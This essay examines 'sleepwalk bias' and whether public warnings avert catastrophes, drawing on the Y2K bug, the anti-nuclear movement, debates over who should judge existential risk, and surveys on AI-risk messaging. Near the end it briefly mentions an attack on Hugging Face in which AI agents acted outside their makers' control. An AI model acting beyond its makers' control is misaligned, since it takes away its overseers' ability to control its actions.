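People who predict a disaster often underestimate how much others will do to avoid it when they can see it coming. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this error "sleepwalk bias" in a 2016 essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. His examples include Karl Marx's belief that the ruling classes would not act to avert a revolution, and various forecasts that the world would run short of resources.

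Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also confuse predictions, which describe what will happen, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. The confusion may be useful. People know that somebody will probably act, so a warning about what will happen "if nobody does anything" is not very alarming. A flat prediction of disaster frightens people more, and may frighten them into preventing it, which would make the prediction false.

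*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay, recommends making conditional predictions instead. A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 5% if nobody acts and 2% if somebody does can be right whatever people decide. Voters can also see from the two figures how much acting would reduce the risk, which they couldn't learn from a single alarming number.

The idea of sleepwalk bias supports campaigners' belief that publicity works, because people can respond only to dangers they have noticed. But it also implies that the danger is smaller than campaigners think, since they have probably underestimated the response. Schubert pointed out, though, that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too, if people hear that others will solve the problem and therefore do nothing.

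The argument's weakness is that anyone can choose examples to fit it. Readers of the essay replied with disasters that people failed to prevent. European diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats, but launched many with empty seats. Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than others expect. Testing this would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which one reader noted would be hard to collect.

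After this discussion Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too quickly for people to react.
- It is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or people cannot easily observe it coming.
- People can see the danger, but voters care more about immediate concerns.
- The people who need to act are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost.
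- The technical problem is harder than it first seemed.

The list is more useful than the general claim because it gives reasons to expect a good response to some warnings and a poor response to others.

### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug is the standard example of both a disaster that warnings prevented and a false alarm. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many systems would read "00" as 1900. Specialists feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail on 1 January 2000.

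Estimates of what governments and companies spent on repairs worldwide range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, and the American government put the cost to the United States at around $100 billion. In 1998 President Clinton appointed an official to coordinate the work, and Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the problem.

Little went wrong at midnight. The United States temporarily lost the use of a system that processed images from spy satellites. Alarms and monitoring equipment failed at some Japanese nuclear plants, without endangering anyone. A more serious error, at a hospital in Sheffield, England, took months to discover. A computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of the risk that their babies would have Down's syndrome.

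Sceptics argue that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted, because countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. Italy, for example, started its preparations late. The American government had been worried enough about Russia and Ukraine to let non-essential embassy staff leave before the new year, yet neither country had serious trouble. Many small American businesses had decided to wait and repair whatever broke. If the bug had been as dangerous as the warnings implied, some of these countries and businesses should have suffered badly.

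This is strong evidence that the warnings exaggerated the danger, but it does not show that the repairs were useless. The less prepared countries generally relied less on computers, especially the kind of decades-old custom software that ran American banks and pension systems. They also benefited from other people's work, since software companies sent corrected versions to customers everywhere and early investigators had already learned which machines didn't need repairs. A small shop could also fix its till on 2 January more easily than a bank could have corrected millions of wrong balances.

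Engineers could also test for the failure in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, while most catastrophes can't be tested this way. When Chrysler tried this at a factory in 1997, the security system would not let people out of the building. Such tests give direct evidence of what would have happened to the tested machines without repairs. Some of the spending probably prevented serious disruption, but much of the rest was probably unnecessary.

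The bug met hardly any of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking. The table compares it with a loss of control over AI. The entries are judgements, and experts would dispute several in the last column.

| Condition for sleepwalking | Year 2000 bug | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to react | No, everyone knew the date | Possibly, and nobody knows the date |
| Uncertain or hard to observe | Partly, but engineers could test for it | Yes |
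| Less salient than other concerns | Not by 1999 | Yes, though less so in 2026 |
| Conflict or free-riding | Little, since each company was mainly protecting itself | Yes, between companies and between countries |
| Harder than it first seemed | No, the work was tedious but well understood | Unknown |

Publicity about the Y2K bug was also unusually safe. It did not give enemies an idea for a weapon, as Western warnings apparently did for al-Qaeda, or tempt anyone to build a dangerous technology first, as warnings about AI tempted OpenAI's founders. The main risk was panic, so the Federal Reserve printed about $50 billion in extra banknotes in case frightened customers emptied their accounts, but few did. The case shows that warnings can work under very favourable conditions. An engineered epidemic would be a harder test because it might spread before anyone knew it existed.

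### The movement against nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is a closer comparison, since it could kill hundreds of millions of people and rival governments would have to cooperate to prevent it. The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case that ordinary people helped prevent one. In his three-volume history, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, he argues that governments mostly wanted to keep and improve their nuclear weapons, and that protest forced them to accept limits they would otherwise have rejected.

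His early evidence comes from open-air nuclear tests, which spread radioactive dust around the world in the 1950s. Parents learned that the dust was getting into milk and children's teeth, and scientists organised petitions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing in 1958, then signed a treaty in 1963 banning all but underground tests. The treaty almost certainly protected people from radiation, but it did much less to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. Once the dust was gone, the public largely lost interest. People had demanded an end to the harm they could observe, and governments could end it without giving up the weapons.

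The second large wave of protest came in the early 1980s. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed in 1980 that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn voters approved the idea in nine of the ten states that held advisory referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

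President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and the superpowers never adopted it, but Wittner credits the movement with changing Reagan's policy. Reagan had criticised earlier arms control treaties, but in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in western Europe, he offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles there if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Former officials, including the national security adviser Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze campaign as a serious political threat. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated this class of missiles. Wittner adds that Gorbachev had listened to antinuclear scientists and doctors from the West.

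There are at least three other explanations for the treaty. Reagan had hated nuclear weapons long before the demonstrations, so he may have needed little persuading. Gorbachev had a failing economy and good reasons to cut military spending. Supporters of Reagan's military policy argue that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only because NATO had deployed its own in 1983, against the protesters' wishes. If the protesters had stopped that deployment, Reagan would have had less to trade.

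The timing supports giving Gorbachev much of the credit. He took power in March 1985, after the American freeze campaign had faded, and serious agreements followed within three years. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide grew throughout the protests, peaking at about 70,000 in 1986, and most of the later reduction to roughly 12,000 came when few people were demonstrating. Protest cannot have been the main cause of those cuts. It may still have mattered earlier, by giving Reagan a reason to make an offer that Gorbachev later found useful. Former officials' statements support this, though people remember their motives imperfectly after fifteen years.

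A popular cause may matter little at the polls, as the US election of 1984 shows. Large majorities told pollsters they wanted a nuclear freeze, and the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported one, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Many voters evidently agreed with the movement but cared more about other issues. Polls on AI later showed the same gap between concern and salience.

Wittner also has to explain Soviet behavior. The Soviet authorities harassed and arrested members of an independent peace group in Moscow, and no Soviet leader had to worry about losing votes. Soviet citizens could therefore put much less pressure on their government than Western protesters could, and the West's influence on Soviet policy depended on who was in charge. Gorbachev was willing to listen to foreign scientists, but a different leader might have treated Western protests as a sign that NATO was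 weak.

### Who should decide what counts as a catastrophe

Another argument for debate is that a small group has no right to decide for everyone which dangers matter, and is likely to decide badly. The argument would hold even if public pressure rarely changed anything. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) direct this criticism at the study of existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential work in the field depends on an unusual set of values. On this view, the future matters mainly because it could contain an enormous amount of happiness, much of it in beings more advanced than present humans, and losing that potential would be a catastrophe. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's definitions. They say these would class a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years, but without major technical progress, as an existential catastrophe,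 along with extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would probably call that billion-year future a success.

Few surveys measure how common such values are. Cremer and Kemp cite one in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that judges actions by their results, and the field relies on a narrower version. They also point out that the field's researchers are concentrated in a few elite universities and get much of their money from very rich donors, yet advise governments and the United Nations. Such a group might recommend a response that did more harm than the original danger, and outsiders would have little chance to object. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and a much wider range of people to judge the policies.

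One reply is that experts judge technical danger better than the public. A vote cannot establish whether the immune system would detect a mirror bacterium. The public was far more worried about GM food than scientists were, and later evidence mostly supported the scientists. A government that set its priorities by public concern around 2000 would have focused on GM soya and neglected engineered viruses.

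This is a good reply to anyone who wants citizens to estimate probabilities, but a weaker one to Cremer and Kemp, whose main complaint is about values. A virologist can estimate how likely an experiment is to cause an epidemic, but has no special authority on how much risk other people should accept in return for a vaccine. The Cambridge hearings of 1976 show one possible way to divide the work. Citizens there took their facts from experts on both sides, then made their own judgement about precautions.

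Deferring to experts also gives no clear answer when they disagree. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, but Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2%, so a substantial minority must have given much higher figures. Somebody has to decide how to act on these estimates, and that depends partly on how cautious a society wants to be.

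Supporters of wider debate add that it helps to correct mistakes. Experts who talk mainly to one another may all overlook the same question, and an outsider may raise it, as the Cambridge board did when it asked about diseases that might take years to appear. But outsiders also introduce errors, and alarm about a trivial risk can grow as people repeat it, in what is called an availability cascade. Openness gives a society more chances to revise a decision, but the new decision may not be better.

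A fair process also does not necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. Well-informed voters might accept a larger risk in exchange for cheaper medicine or a military advantage. Their decision would be more legitimate than one made by a few researchers, but it would still be more dangerous. It is also unclear whose vote should count, because an epidemic would not stop at the border of the country that approved the experiment, and future generations would have had no say.

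### Whether learning about AI risk changes views on policy

All of these arguments depend on debate affecting what people think. The Harvard event of March 2026, at which Nate Soares argued that AI could cause extinction, is one of the few direct tests. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The average rose by only six points. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to another. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer.

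The event did make people surer of their views. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had known little about the subject. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, but newcomers' estimates were higher than experts' afterwards. Further publicity may therefore change fewer minds once most people have heard the case.

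Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The survey did not ask whether they would support a particular law, and it could not show whether they would act. Soares also co-wrote the study, though the audience answered anonymously.

A larger German survey, conducted by telephone with 1,506 people in June 2023, did include questions about regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict others. Interest in AI strongly predicted whether someone had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules, but it barely predicted whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. Support for legal requirements also differed little with how well informed people felt or whether they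 discussed AI with friends.

The best predictor of support for legal requirements was what people thought of the European rules. Among those who thought the rules were not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought them too strict. This finding is nearly circular, since people who find rules too strict will be less keen on having them. But the main predictor of whether people thought the rules adequate was fear of losing control of AI. People's fears were therefore somewhat connected to their views on policy, even though their general interest in AI was not.

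Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that engagement with the subject did not translate directly into support for regulation. That may be too strong, because in their own figures support was 92% among people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not. Awareness also had little room to raise support, since 90% of Germans already wanted legal requirements. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so the results cannot show whether learning more would change an uninterested person's view.

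### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

Even people who accept a warning may not act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public on AI, and argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking about extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. People also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They note that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement by late 2025.

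A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

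The experiment ranks the themes but cannot show how well any of them works. The scores could have been the same whether all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives or none would. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. Choosing a message on a screen is much easier than writing to a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom thought of political action as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

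The freeze campaign is an obvious objection, because it drew as many as a million people into the streets over a danger that could have ended civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in the 1980s. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI had no such precedent when they ran their test. The attack on Hugging Face nine months later gave people a real example of AI agents acting outside their makers' control, though it injured nobody. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, so its result may be out of date.

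A more serious problem is that people who mobilise over jobs or children may not get laws that reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to draw attention to AI in general and create demand for broader rules. The defeat of the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws supports this view, since most of the campaigners against it were worried about harms other than a catastrophe. The 2026 elections are less encouraging, because voters' anger about electricity bills mostly led to restrictions on data centres.
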